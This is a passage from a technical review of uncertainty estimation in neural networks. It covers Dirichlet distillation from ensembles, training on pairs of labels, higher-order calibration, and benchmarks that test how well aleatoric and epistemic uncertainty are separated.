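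A ranking is also not enough when someone uses the evidence as a count. Suppose two networks learn from equally large datasets, one with λ = 0.01 and the other with λ = 0.001. For the same case, the first outputs 80 units of evidence for a disease and 20 against, while the second outputs 500 for and 500 against. Cumulative fusion in subjective logic adds the evidence and gives a probability of 53%, close to the second network's 50%. The second network has ten times the influence only because its developer chose a smaller penalty.

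## Giving the spread of a predicted Dirichlet a meaning

When each training input has only one label, the labels do not determine the Dirichlet strength S, so in practice the developer sets it through the penalty. With extra information, a network can learn the spread instead. If many models have already made predictions, the network can learn to reproduce the spread of those predictions. If each training input has two or more independent labels, the network can learn how much the true probabilities vary among inputs that it can't tell apart.

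### Copying the spread of many models

Suppose 100 models classify the same photograph. Their 100 sets of class probabilities are a sample from a second-order distribution, which ordinary labels can't supply. In distillation, a single new network learns to output the Dirichlet distribution that makes this sample most probable. If q_j(x) is the vector of class probabilities from model j and α(x) is the new network's output, the loss is

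loss = −Σ_x Σ_j log Dir(q_j(x); α(x))

where x runs over the training inputs. The new network then needs only one pass per prediction.

The meaning of S now depends on why the models differ. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* compares three sources of models. EnD² copies an ensemble whose members differ in their random starting weights and the randomness of training. S2D copies repeated dropout passes through one network. Bootstrap-Distill, which Shen and colleagues propose, copies networks that each learned from a different random 80% of the training data.

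The two earlier coin datasets have 8 heads in 10 tosses and 8,000 heads in 10,000. The standard bootstrap resamples each dataset with replacement to make many new ones of the same size, and estimates the probability of heads from each new one. The estimates have a standard deviation of 0.126 for the small dataset and 0.004 for the large one. Beta distributions with the same means and variances have S = 9 and S = 9,999, so resampling makes S grow with the number of tosses without anyone choosing λ.

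Bootstrap-Distill draws its subsets without replacement. Two subsets of 80% of the data each overlap heavily, so their estimates vary less. For the coin, S would be 35 and 39,995, which is about four times too large but still grows with the data. The factor will differ for neural networks, because random starting weights add spread. Both kinds of resampling, like the reference distribution described earlier, produce no spread if all ten tosses were heads.

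In Shen and colleagues' tests, the mutual information from Bootstrap-Distill fell steadily as the training set grew, which did not happen with the ordinary evidential networks. The gains in detecting unfamiliar images were less consistent. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and mutual information as the measure, Bootstrap-Distill had an average detection score of 94.9 over four unfamiliar datasets, and EnD² had 93.3. Belief Matching, an evidential method with a variational loss and no extra models, scored 94.3. On the harder CIFAR-100, EnD² scored 75.7 and Belief Matching 70.6, and Shen and colleagues report that Bootstrap-Distill also had a clear advantage. S2D did worse than Belief Matching on both datasets. On artificially damaged CIFAR-100 images it scored 31.6, well below chance, so it usually rated damaged images as more familiar than intact ones.

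The Fisher-information method scored slightly higher than Bootstrap-Distill at finding mistakes on familiar CIFAR-100 images (86.1 against 85.7), but it also made many more mistakes, with an accuracy of 55.9% compared with 65.4%.

EnD² and Bootstrap-Distill each required training 100 networks before the final one. S2D required only one, plus 100 passes over the training images. Training fewer networks would save compute, but detection with Bootstrap-Distill improved as their number rose from 5 to 100, especially on CIFAR-100. All three methods began distillation at a temperature of 5, which softens the class probabilities, and gradually lowered it to 1. Without softening, probabilities close to zero have very large negative logarithms, which can dominate the loss.

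Another problem is that the new network learns the models' disagreement only on training images. The members of an EnD² ensemble were all trained on the labels of those images and may agree on them far more than on new ones. Bootstrap-Distill probably has less of this problem, because each training image was left out of the training data for about 20 of its 100 networks. On an unfamiliar input, however, the new network must still extrapolate the disagreement. Even a perfect copy would fail to show uncertainty where the original models agree by accident, as the three classifiers in the earlier ensemble example did far from their data.

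### Fitting a Dirichlet directly to an ensemble

One can also skip the new network and calculate a Dirichlet distribution from the ensemble's predictions each time. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, do this by matching means and variances. If the probabilities that the networks give class k have mean m_k and variance v_k, the Dirichlet variance formula gives an estimate of S for that class:

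S_k = m_k(1 − m_k)/v_k − 1

The method averages these estimates over the classes, leaving out any that are negative or infinite, and sets α_k = m_k S. For example, if three networks give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.01, so S is 15 and the result is Beta(12, 3). If they give 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81 instead, S is 1,599.

When there are more than two classes, small changes in the predictions can greatly change the averaged estimate. Suppose two networks predict (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The first two classes each give S = 11, and the method discards the third because its variance is zero. If the predictions change slightly to (0.5, 0.301, 0.199) and (0.3, 0.499, 0.201), the third class gives an estimate of about 80,000, and the average rises to about 26,700. The predictions for the first two classes differ almost as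 much as before, but the fitted distribution now has almost no spread. A median or a weighted average would avoid this.

Strong disagreement between networks causes a different problem for subjective logic. If half of the networks give a class a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01, the fitted S is 0.04. With a prior weight of 2, the vacuity would be about 50. Vacuity cannot exceed 1, so this distribution, like Beta(0.5, 0.5), has no corresponding opinion. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki avoid the problem by measuring uncertainty with the total variance of the class probabilities.

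They tested the method on DermaMNIST, a set of 10,015 images of skin conditions in seven classes, with an ensemble of 50 networks. For comparison, they trained two evidential networks, one with squared error and exponential evidence and one with the averaged logarithmic loss. Each system left images unclassified when their variance was above a threshold. They set this threshold on separate images to allow about 10% errors.

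| | Ensemble-fitted Dirichlet | Evidential, squared error | Evidential, logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 1,002 test images | 79.7% | 75.2% | 76.1% |
| Logarithmic loss on all test images | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.71 |
| Images accepted | 701 | 559 | 634 |
| Accuracy on accepted images | 89.9% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Images accepted and correct | 630 | 511 | 579 |

The ensemble accepted the most images but also made more errors on them. The comparison gives little evidence about the Dirichlet distribution itself. Its mean is exactly the ensemble's averaged prediction, so the higher accuracy and lower logarithmic loss come from averaging 50 networks. Those networks trained for 1,000 epochs in total, compared with 30 for each evidential network, and all 50 must run for every prediction. A fairer test would rank the same averaged predictions by their entropy. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki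 also tried refining the fit by maximum likelihood, but this took more computation and brought no consistent improvement. They did not test unfamiliar inputs.

### What a second toss reveals

Repeated labels provide a more direct check on the spread, because they depend on the true probabilities and not on a set of models. Suppose one bag contains only fair coins, while in another, half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. If we toss each coin we draw once, we get heads about half the time from either bag, so we can't tell the bags apart however many coins we draw. If we toss each coin twice, the two results always match for the second bag but only about half the time for the first.

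In general, a coin whose probability of heads is θ gives two heads with probability θ². Averaging over the coins in the bag gives

P(two heads) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

and therefore

Var(θ) = P(two heads) − P(heads)²

The probability of heads on a single toss depends only on E[θ], while the probabilities for a pair of tosses also depend on the variance of θ. With each of the four bags below, a single toss gives heads half the time.

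| Coins in the bag | Two heads | One of each | Two tails | Variance of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Every bias equally common | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.083 |
| Half land heads 90% of the time, half 10% | 41% | 18% | 41% | 0.16 |
| Half two-headed, half two-tailed | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 |

The loss has to score the two tosses together. If we enter them as separate training examples, the average loss again depends only on E[θ], not on the variance.

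### Training on pairs of answers

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) apply this to neural networks by training a network to predict two independent answers to the same input, such as two people's labels for a photograph. With ten classes, the output is a 10 × 10 table of probabilities, one for each pair of labels, and the loss is the usual logarithmic loss on the observed pair.

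The table gives the probability of an answer y by itself, p(y), and the probability that the second answer is y when the first one was, p(y | y). The network's estimate of the variance of the true probability is

V(y) = p(y) [p(y | y) − p(y)]

Johnson and colleagues compare this to letting a student look at someone else's answer. An expert who knows the true probabilities gains nothing from looking. For the bag of fair coins, seeing one head leaves the probability of another at 1/2, so V is zero. For the bag in which every bias is equally common, seeing one head raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3, so V is 1/2 × 1/6, or about 0.083.

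This also gives S a meaning that we can test. Under a Dirichlet distribution, seeing one label of class k raises that class's probability from α_k/S to (α_k + 1)/(S + 1). A pair model predicts this change, so with two classes we can recover S from its output:

S = [1 − p(y | y)] / [p(y | y) − p(y)]

If seeing a label once raises its predicted probability from 1/2 to 2/3, the Dirichlet's parameters sum to S = 2, which gives the flat Beta(1, 1). We can check S against real pairs of labels by measuring how often the second label matches the first.

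Pairs can also expose a model that is too simple. In the earlier germination example, every logistic regression trained on enough seeds predicts one third at all temperatures, so an ensemble has no spread. But two seeds at the same temperature always have the same outcome, so both germinate in one third of cases. A model that predicts one third for each seed and one third for both has a variance of 1/3 − 1/9, or 2/9. This equals the average squared error of the one-third prediction, so the variance correctly estimates the model's error even though the model can't identify the temperatures at which seeds germinate.

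### What the guarantee covers

Pair predictions are calibrated if, among inputs with the same predicted table, each pair of labels occurs as often as the table predicts. Johnson and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between p(y) and the true probability then equals V(y) for those inputs. They make no assumption about the process that generates the labels.

The guarantee applies to groups of inputs drawn from the same source as the data, and the prediction for a particular input can be much further off. For any fraction β, at most that fraction of the inputs have an error of √(V/β) or more, which gives an interval around the prediction, though it can be wide. With V = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the limit is 0.45, so a prediction of 50% would mean only that at least 95% of such inputs have true probabilities between 5% and 95%.

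Trained networks are never perfectly calibrated, so Johnson and colleagues add a correction for problems with two classes. The correction uses a separate set of inputs, each with two labels coded as 0 or 1. If the network predicts p and the labels are y₁ and y₂, the product (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) equals the squared error of p on average, because the noise in the two labels is independent. Dividing this product by the reported variance and averaging over the inputs gives the factor by which the network understates its error. Widening the intervals by a cautious estimate of this factor makes them valid even for a badly calibrated network. However, a demonstration with tight intervals used a million pairs of labels.

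To test the method on photographs, they used CIFAR-10H, in which at least 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They treated the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the pixels in the middle of each image. The table compares the variance each method gave with the actual squared error, both summed over the classes. The other methods received the same pairs of labels as separate examples.

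| Method | Reported | Actual | Reported, harder | Actual, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Original evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder images, but its estimated variance did not change. The estimates from pair prediction with SNGP were close to the actual error on both the standard and the harder images. Its accuracy on the standard images was 94.9%, the same as ordinary SNGP's. The pair networks sometimes overfitted the small dataset and predicted negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a penalty for them.

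The same table of pairs can help a system avoid answers that an expert would never give. Johnson and colleagues prove that, among answers with a given p(y) and p(y | y), the share whose true probability is zero is at most 1 − p(y)/p(y | y). For example, if a network gives an answer a probability of 0.2, but 0.8 after being shown that one expert gave it, up to 75% of such answers might be ones that no expert would give. They tested this in a simulated world where experts cross a frozen lake and always avoid an unsafe patch, whose position changes and which the network was shown only half the time. With this share limited to 5%, the system rejected risky crossings when the patch was hidden and went around the lake.

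### More than two labels

Two labels per input determine the variance of the true probabilities, but not their whole distribution. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extend the idea to any number of labels. A predictor is higher-order calibrated if each second-order distribution it outputs matches the distribution of true probabilities among all inputs that receive it. For example, if a higher-order calibrated system gives equal weight to a 0% and a 100% chance of needing a cast for a group of X-rays, half of those patients certainly need a cast and the other half certainly don't.

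Under this condition, the aleatoric estimate in the earlier entropy split equals the average true entropy over the inputs that share an output. The mutual information equals the average divergence of those inputs' true probabilities from the group's mean. Epistemic uncertainty is thus the variation in true probabilities that the predictor misses by giving different inputs the same output.

With k labels per input, one can learn the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^k. Two labels are enough for the variance split, because θ(1 − θ) contains no power above θ², but they are not enough for entropy. The bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10% has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, and so does a bag of 32% two-headed, 32% two-tailed and 36% fair coins. If one coin is drawn and tossed up to three times, the results have the same probabilities for both bags. Yet the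 average entropy is 0.47 bits in the first bag and 0.36 in the second. The probabilities first differ at four tosses, which all land heads in 32.8% of cases for the first bag and 34.25% for the second.

Ahdritz and colleagues also give a simple way to add this to a finished classifier:

1. Group inputs that receive similar predictions.
2. Collect k labels for each of a sample of inputs in every group.
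3. Record the share of each label for each sampled input.
4. For a new input, output the collection of shares recorded for its group.

They tried it on a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, using half of CIFAR-10H for steps 2 and 3 and the other half for testing. They formed 100 groups, one for each combination of the ten classes and ten confidence levels. The aleatoric estimates became more accurate as k grew, and using more than two labels clearly helped. Images with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to show objects from odd angles or cropped closely, but people still recognised them easily. Images with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were often poor or ambiguous, and annotators disagreed about them.

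To bring the error for one group below 0.1 with 95% confidence, the bound requires about 1,000 inputs with two labels each when there are two classes, but about 8,200 when there are ten. The experiment had only 5,000 images across all 100 groups, so the bound does not guarantee its good results.

Higher-order calibration alone doesn't make a predictor useful. A system that puts every photograph into one group and always outputs the overall spread of true probabilities is perfectly higher-order calibrated, but it can't distinguish a clear picture from a blurred one. The groups have to be fine enough to help with the task, and finer groups need more labels.

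### Scarce labels and unfamiliar inputs

Many problems don't allow repeated labels. Several doctors can read the same X-ray, but a patient's illness takes only one course. Ahdritz and colleagues accept this as a limit of the task, since single outcomes can't show whether patients differ if the predictor can't tell them apart. They also leave open whether a fixed budget is better spent on second labels or on new inputs. Repeated labels are easier to get when a small network learns from a large one, because the large network can supply as many answers as needed. However, the variance then measures how well the small network has learned to predict the large one's answers.

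The labels must also be independent. Suppose every case in a group is a true 50–50 judgement, but the second doctor copies the first one's answer 20% of the time. Both then answer "yes" in 30% of cases instead of 25%, and the formula gives a variance of 0.05 when the true value is zero. Two doctors' opinions about an X-ray also measure how much doctors disagree, rather than the outcome itself. If all the doctors make the same mistake, it can't be detected from the predicted probability or the variance.

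For inputs far from the data, repeated labels have the same weakness as distillation. In Young's earlier example, every training input is 0 and a hidden bit decides the label at input 1. With a thousand labels for each training example, we could measure the noise at input 0 precisely but would learn nothing about input 1. SNGP's distance-based features might make a pair model less confident far from the data, but Johnson and colleagues tested that combination only on images from the same source as the training data. Ahdritz and colleagues list how to detect unfamiliar inputs as an open question.

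## How well the two parts separate when measured

Checking an aleatoric estimate requires the outcome's true probabilities. For an epistemic estimate, one needs to know how far the prediction is from those probabilities, or how uncertain they remain given the training data. Ordinary datasets contain neither, because each input has only one label. Many studies have therefore used substitutes. They treat disagreement among annotators as the true noise, test whether epistemic uncertainty is higher on out-of-distribution inputs, or check that the two estimates don't simply rise and fall together. More recent studies generate labels from a known process, or compare predictions with many human labels for the same image.

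### Two earlier tests

In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) compared four methods: standard dropout, a version of dropout that drops weights instead of units, ensembles of five networks, and Flipout, which samples weights from normal distributions. They first trained networks on 1,000 points from a noisy curve, with x between 0 and 10. The noise grew almost in proportion to x, so it was about 1.5 times as large at x = 15 as at x = 10. But beyond x = 10, the noise estimates from the ensemble and Flipout stayed constant. The networks couldn't learn from the training data whether the noise would keep growing, so an aleatoric estimate far from the data is also a guess.

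The second test used photographs of faces, each labelled by ten people choosing among eight emotions. Flipout gave almost no epistemic uncertainty, even for faces it misclassified. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori suspect that its method of reducing variance during training is the cause. But they had also switched off its prior, and without a prior, training favours collapsing the distribution over the weights to a point. Unpenalised evidential losses favour a similar collapse. They rated ensembles best overall. For the faces, they judged how well the two kinds of uncertainty separated by inspecting the five most ambiguous images, which is more a demonstration than a measurement.

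*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) is a much larger comparison, covering 19 methods on CIFAR-10 and 18 of them on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Twelve of the methods output a second-order distribution, so the entropy split applies to them. For these, the researchers measured the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. The researchers concluded that no method separated the two parts.

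Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates is unavoidable. ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so a network is trained on fewer of them. To estimate this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues measured the correlation between annotators' disagreement and the networks' epistemic estimates, which was at most 0.45. They attributed the remaining correlation between the two estimates to the formulas for splitting uncertainty. But errors in the epistemic estimates weaken the measured correlation with disagreement, so the unavoidable part may be larger than 0.45.

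They also tested each kind of uncertainty separately. Almost all methods had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with annotator disagreement. The method that best detected slightly corrupted images used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training data, relative to their usual spread. The researchers had tuned it on the same corruptions, and its advantage disappeared when they made the corruptions one level more severe. Its scores were unrelated to annotator disagreement, and their correlation with the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions was only 0.15.

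Mucsányi and colleagues therefore suggest combining two specialised methods instead of splitting one distribution. This seems promising, but a low correlation between the two estimates isn't enough to show that it works, because random numbers would also be uncorrelated with the aleatoric estimate and would be useless as a measure of ignorance.

### When noise and ignorance occur together

The true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may themselves be correlated, so a high correlation between their estimates doesn't prove that a method failed to separate them. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, checked this with CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels per picture. They treated the share of labels each class received as its true probability and calculated each network's excess risk, which they call regret. The correlation between the true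 noise and the excess risk was 0.87.

Suppose a network trained on one label per picture gives "cat" a probability of 99% for two pictures. For the first, 99% of people say "cat", so there is little noise and no excess risk. For the second, 60% say "cat" and 40% say "dog", so the noise is high. The excess risk is also high, at 1.18 nats, because the network is far too confident. If a network's errors are mostly of this kind, accurate estimates of its two uncertainties should be strongly correlated. In that case, the correlation of 0.93 between the estimates on CIFAR-10 is only slightly too high.

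The fifty labels are only a sample. If 2% of people would call a certain cat a dog, there is a 36% chance that none of the fifty annotators will. Johnson and colleagues treated the same label shares as true probabilities when they tested pair prediction, so their results have this limitation too.

### Posterior risk

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) avoid human labels by generating the outcomes themselves. They also propose a new target for epistemic estimates, because the two usual ones can wrongly be zero. The spread of beliefs is wrongly zero in the germination example, and so is excess risk for the newcomer with a fair coin.

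Their target, posterior risk, is the expected loss of the actual prediction, averaged over all the processes that remain plausible given the training data. The probabilities of those processes come from a "reference posterior", which is the exact Bayesian answer for the process that generated the data. It doesn't depend on the method under test. With squared error, posterior risk has three parts:

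posterior risk = average noise + spread of the plausible means + (prediction − average plausible mean)²

The aleatoric uncertainty is the noise variance. The epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the possible means plus the squared difference between the prediction and their average. Suppose that, given the data, the possible values of a parcel's mean delivery time have an average of 3 days and a variance of 1, and the noise variance is 2. If a network predicts 5 days, its epistemic uncertainty is 1 + (5 − 3)² = 5 and its posterior risk is 2 + 5 = 7. The network's own distribution over the mean might have a variance of only 0.2. If the true mean were 5 days, the network's excess risk would be zero, even though the data gave no particular reason to predict 5.

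Wizgall and colleagues kept the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets but replaced the outcomes with artificial ones. They drew the underlying functions from three kinds of prior (Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees and small Bayesian neural networks) and combined each with four patterns of noise and two patterns of data coverage. This gave 312 tasks, each repeated ten times. They tested 17 methods by the rank correlation between each estimate and its true value.

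Averaged over the datasets, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The distance-based SNGP with an added noise output and a variational latent Gaussian process (VLGP) did best on both. The two worst were DEUP, which predicts a model's excess error, and the evidential network. The tasks may have been hard for DEUP, because each input has only one outcome.

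Every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of the plausible functions more closely than it followed the full epistemic uncertainty, which includes the prediction's error. The estimates were therefore better indicators of scarce data than of wrong predictions. This fits the objection that a posterior over the weights doesn't reflect a poor model class or poor training.

The benchmark also tested spectral normalisation, which limits how far a network's layers can stretch distances. This limit raised the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 or 0.11 for four methods that use a single network's features. Stronger weight decay, a common way to restrain a network, gave at most half that gain. Ensembles and dropout didn't benefit from spectral normalisation, because their estimates come from disagreement between models.

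The true aleatoric uncertainty and the spread of the plausible functions had an average correlation of 0.42, so part of the entanglement in the estimates is real. Wizgall and colleagues subtract the true correlation from the correlation between a method's two estimates to find the excess. An ensemble's estimates were slightly less entangled than the true values (−0.07), SNGP's were slightly more (+0.04), and the evidential network's were clearly more (+0.15). Most methods look worse if the target is the full epistemic uncertainty, because its true correlation with the aleatoric uncertainty is lower. The excess is then +0.10 for the ensemble and +0.35 for the evidential network.

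The most extreme case was a set of boosted trees that outputs the same four parameters as evidential regression, where the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had a correlation of 1.00. This would happen if υ, the ratio of the aleatoric to the epistemic variance, hardly varied between inputs.

These results are the most direct test of the split so far, but they cover only regression on tabular data. Methods also did somewhat better when the true functions came from a prior like their own, though the best and worst methods were the same under all three priors. It is unclear whether the Gaussian-process methods would also lead on photographs, where distance between inputs is a much less reliable measure of similarity.

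### What detecting unfamiliar inputs can show

Out-of-distribution detection is the most common test of epistemic estimates. Valdenegro-Toro recommends model uncertainty as the "premier method" for this task and expects it to be close to zero for inputs like the training data and high for others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that uncertainty about an input's label differs from uncertainty about where the input came from.

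Either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty can be high while the other is low. For example, a familiar picture may have an uncertain label. ImageNet contains many pictures with several objects, any of which could be the right answer, and networks are usually uncertain about them. When Li and colleagues compared these pictures with pictures of classes missing from ImageNet, uncertainty was higher for the unfamiliar picture in only about 60% of comparisons.

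A network may also give an unfamiliar picture a confident label. For example, one trained to distinguish cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog happens to match the features it uses to identify trucks. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, using thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures. With the usual uncertainty scores, these thresholds also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average. Measuring distance between features doesn't solve the problem either. Training a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks didn't require it to learn how cats differ from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes barely better than chance.

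Even if these scores mix both kinds of uncertainty, Li and colleagues argue that using only the epistemic part would not solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs, because that part disappears with enough familiar data while unfamiliar inputs still exist. When they applied a Laplace approximation to the last layer of a network, its detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew.

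That argument depends on the model class. If the features are fixed and only the last layer's weights are uncertain, enough data will determine those weights and leave no epistemic uncertainty for any input. A more flexible model can stay uncertain about unseen inputs, as in Young's example. But even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty can be low for an unfamiliar input if the answer is obvious, as with the pickup mentioned earlier.

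A test in the benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues shows how much the results depend on the choice of unfamiliar inputs. They trained each method on chemical measurements of white wines and used its epistemic estimate to pick out red wines. Red wines lie far from white ones, so distance alone detects them. The researchers then repeated the test with red and white wines at matched distances from the training data. The scores below are the probability that a random red wine has higher uncertainty than a random white one.

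| Method | All wines | Matched distances |
|---|---|---|
| VLGP | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP with noise output | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| DEUP | 0.590 | 0.521 |
| Evidential network | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

On all wines, the methods ranked in close to the same order as in the main benchmark. After matching, the ranking showed little or no agreement with the benchmark, and ensembles came first. The matched wines still differ clearly in combinations of measurements, though not in distance (last row). A Gaussian process used as a reference also gave the matched red wines somewhat higher uncertainty, so the ensembles' response was justified. Within the white wines, however, VLGP and SNGP tracked the true epistemic uncertainty far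 more closely than the ensembles did. A test on all wines alone would mostly have favored methods that measure distance.

### Different tasks, different winners

Paplhám and colleagues explain these disagreements by working out the ideal score for each task. The best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the density of unfamiliar inputs at a point divided by the density of familiar ones. A kind of picture that makes up 10% of the unfamiliar pictures and 1% of the familiar ones scores 10, whether its label is obvious or completely random. The best score for choosing which input to label next is the expected fall in the retrained model's average error. A rare input on which the model is badly wrong has high excess risk, but labelling it may do very little to reduce the error on other inputs.

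They then tested 14 methods on three tasks and on how well each method's epistemic estimate identified its excess risk. The data were CIFAR-10H, eight smaller image datasets with several labels per picture, and a set of faces whose apparent age several people had guessed. The table shows how closely the ranking by excess risk agreed with the other rankings. The middle column gives the median over the five smaller datasets on which the ranking by excess risk was stable between training runs.

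| Ranking by excess risk compared with | CIFAR-10H | Smaller image datasets | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same test in a second training run | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Detecting unfamiliar but similar images | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Choosing images to label | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Declining uncertain cases | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Success at detection or at choosing images to label is therefore weak evidence that a method estimates its own excess risk well. Excess risk is also a poor guide to which images to label. When Paplhám and colleagues chose images by their true excess risk, the results on the smaller datasets were close to those of random choice or worse. Standard scores such as entropy generally did better.

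Most of the datasets behind the strong agreement in the last row can't show whether a method separates the two parts. Declining the most uncertain cases requires an estimate of total uncertainty, and in these datasets ranking the images by total uncertainty gives much the same order as ranking them by excess risk.

For a stricter test, the researchers considered a system that limits both the average loss and the average excess risk on the cases it accepts. They proved that such a system should rank cases by a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties, with weights that depend on the limits. A method that estimated the two parts well could handle any pair of limits by changing the weights. They measured how far each method fell short of the ideal, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is random.

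Total uncertainty and excess risk clearly differed in only two datasets, one of pictures of pigs and one of plants. On these, combining a typical method's two estimates reduced the shortfall by only 4% and 9% compared with using the better estimate alone, leaving shortfalls of 0.40 and 0.28. This is stronger evidence of poor separation than a high correlation between estimates, because it accounts for the correlation in the data. However, it comes from two datasets with one network design each.

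In the *probly* benchmark, whose implementations Paplhám and colleagues used, different methods also did best on different tasks. On ImageNet, few methods beat an ordinary network at declining uncertain cases, but ensembles and several others clearly beat it at detecting images very different from the training data. The original evidential network and the Posterior Network did worse than the ordinary network on the first task and were among the worst on the second. In the comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, these two were the best at ranking mistakes as more uncertain than correct answers, but they also made more mistakes.

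In *probly*, total uncertainty was at least as good as epistemic uncertainty for choosing which examples to label, and much better on one tabular dataset. In the experiments of Bickford Smith and colleagues, by contrast, mutual information (epistemic) beat predictive entropy (total). *probly* suggests that total uncertainty may do well because aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are useful. On the tabular data, most methods didn't beat an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples. Ensembles did well on CIFAR-10, but mainly because they were better classifiers from the start.

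### Estimates that don't follow data or model size

A more basic check is whether epistemic estimates move in the expected direction. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) say the estimate should fall with more training data and rise with more parameters, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

In ensembles of ten networks trained on parts of CIFAR-10, estimated epistemic uncertainty fell as expected when images were added to a training set of more than about a thousand, but rose when they were added to a smaller one. Simpler networks of different sizes showed a "hole" where mutual information was low for large networks with little data, although it should have been highest there. In that region, estimated epistemic uncertainty was lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, so detecting unfamiliar images this way was less accurate than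 chance.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) offers a possible explanation for the effect of network size. Suppose many networks give a class an average probability of 0.5, with a variance of 0.04. Their mutual information is about 0.08 nats. If we divide the networks at random into groups of 16 and compare the groups' averages, the variance falls to 0.0025 and the mutual information to about 0.005 nats. The predictions still vary within each group, but the averages hide this variation. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may work like such a group, because it averages over many internal units. The predictions of wide networks in an ensemble would then be nearly equal, and their mutual information would be small.

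Kirsch recovered some of the missing uncertainty by extracting varied smaller models from a large network. This result supports this idea but does not rule out others. Losing uncertainty also does not necessarily make a model worse at ranking inputs by uncertainty. Among networks trained on handwritten digits, wider ones had lower mutual information but detected unfamiliar images slightly better.

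A lower estimate may be correct, because a larger network that makes better predictions has less excess risk, however many settings of its weights would fit the data. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) separate the two effects by dividing the avoidable part of a model's loss into a "visible" part, which averaging an ensemble removes, and an "invisible" part, which remains. If single models have an average loss of 1.0, their ensemble has a loss of 0.9 and the unavoidable loss is 0.6, then 0.1 of the avoidable 0.4 is visible.

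Across several families of public models, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced the visible part, disagreement, by about 24% to 37% and the invisible part by about 42% to 53%. Disagreement therefore shrinks as models grow, but it makes up a growing share of what they could still learn. The estimate of that share depends on the loss that no model can avoid when predicting text, which nobody knows exactly. Data had less effect than model size, and in small models the researchers trained themselves, disagreement changed little after the first 25 bytes of text per parameter.

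In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that epistemic estimates usually fell with more data, but rose when dropout was combined with a training procedure that favours flat regions of the loss. As image networks of one type grew larger, the estimates rose under a variational method but not under dropout. The estimates fell as vision transformers, another type, grew larger. If the estimates measured only what the data leave unknown, changing the training procedure shouldn't make them rise with more data.

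Some departures from a smooth decline may be real, though. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) measured the actual divergence between networks' predictions and known class probabilities. This divergence was low with very few images, rose between roughly 2,000 and 10,000, and then fell steadily. The paper attributes the low start to overconfidence, but this explanation is incomplete because overconfident predictions usually diverge more from the truth.

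*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes fixing this with "conflictual" ensembles, in which each member starts with a bias towards a different class. The members disagree until the data outweigh these biases. The ensembles restored both expected trends without hurting performance, but it is unclear why they restored the second trend, because they were designed only to make uncertainty fall with data. Both trends are averages over many inputs, so they don't show that the uncertainty estimate is right for any particular input.

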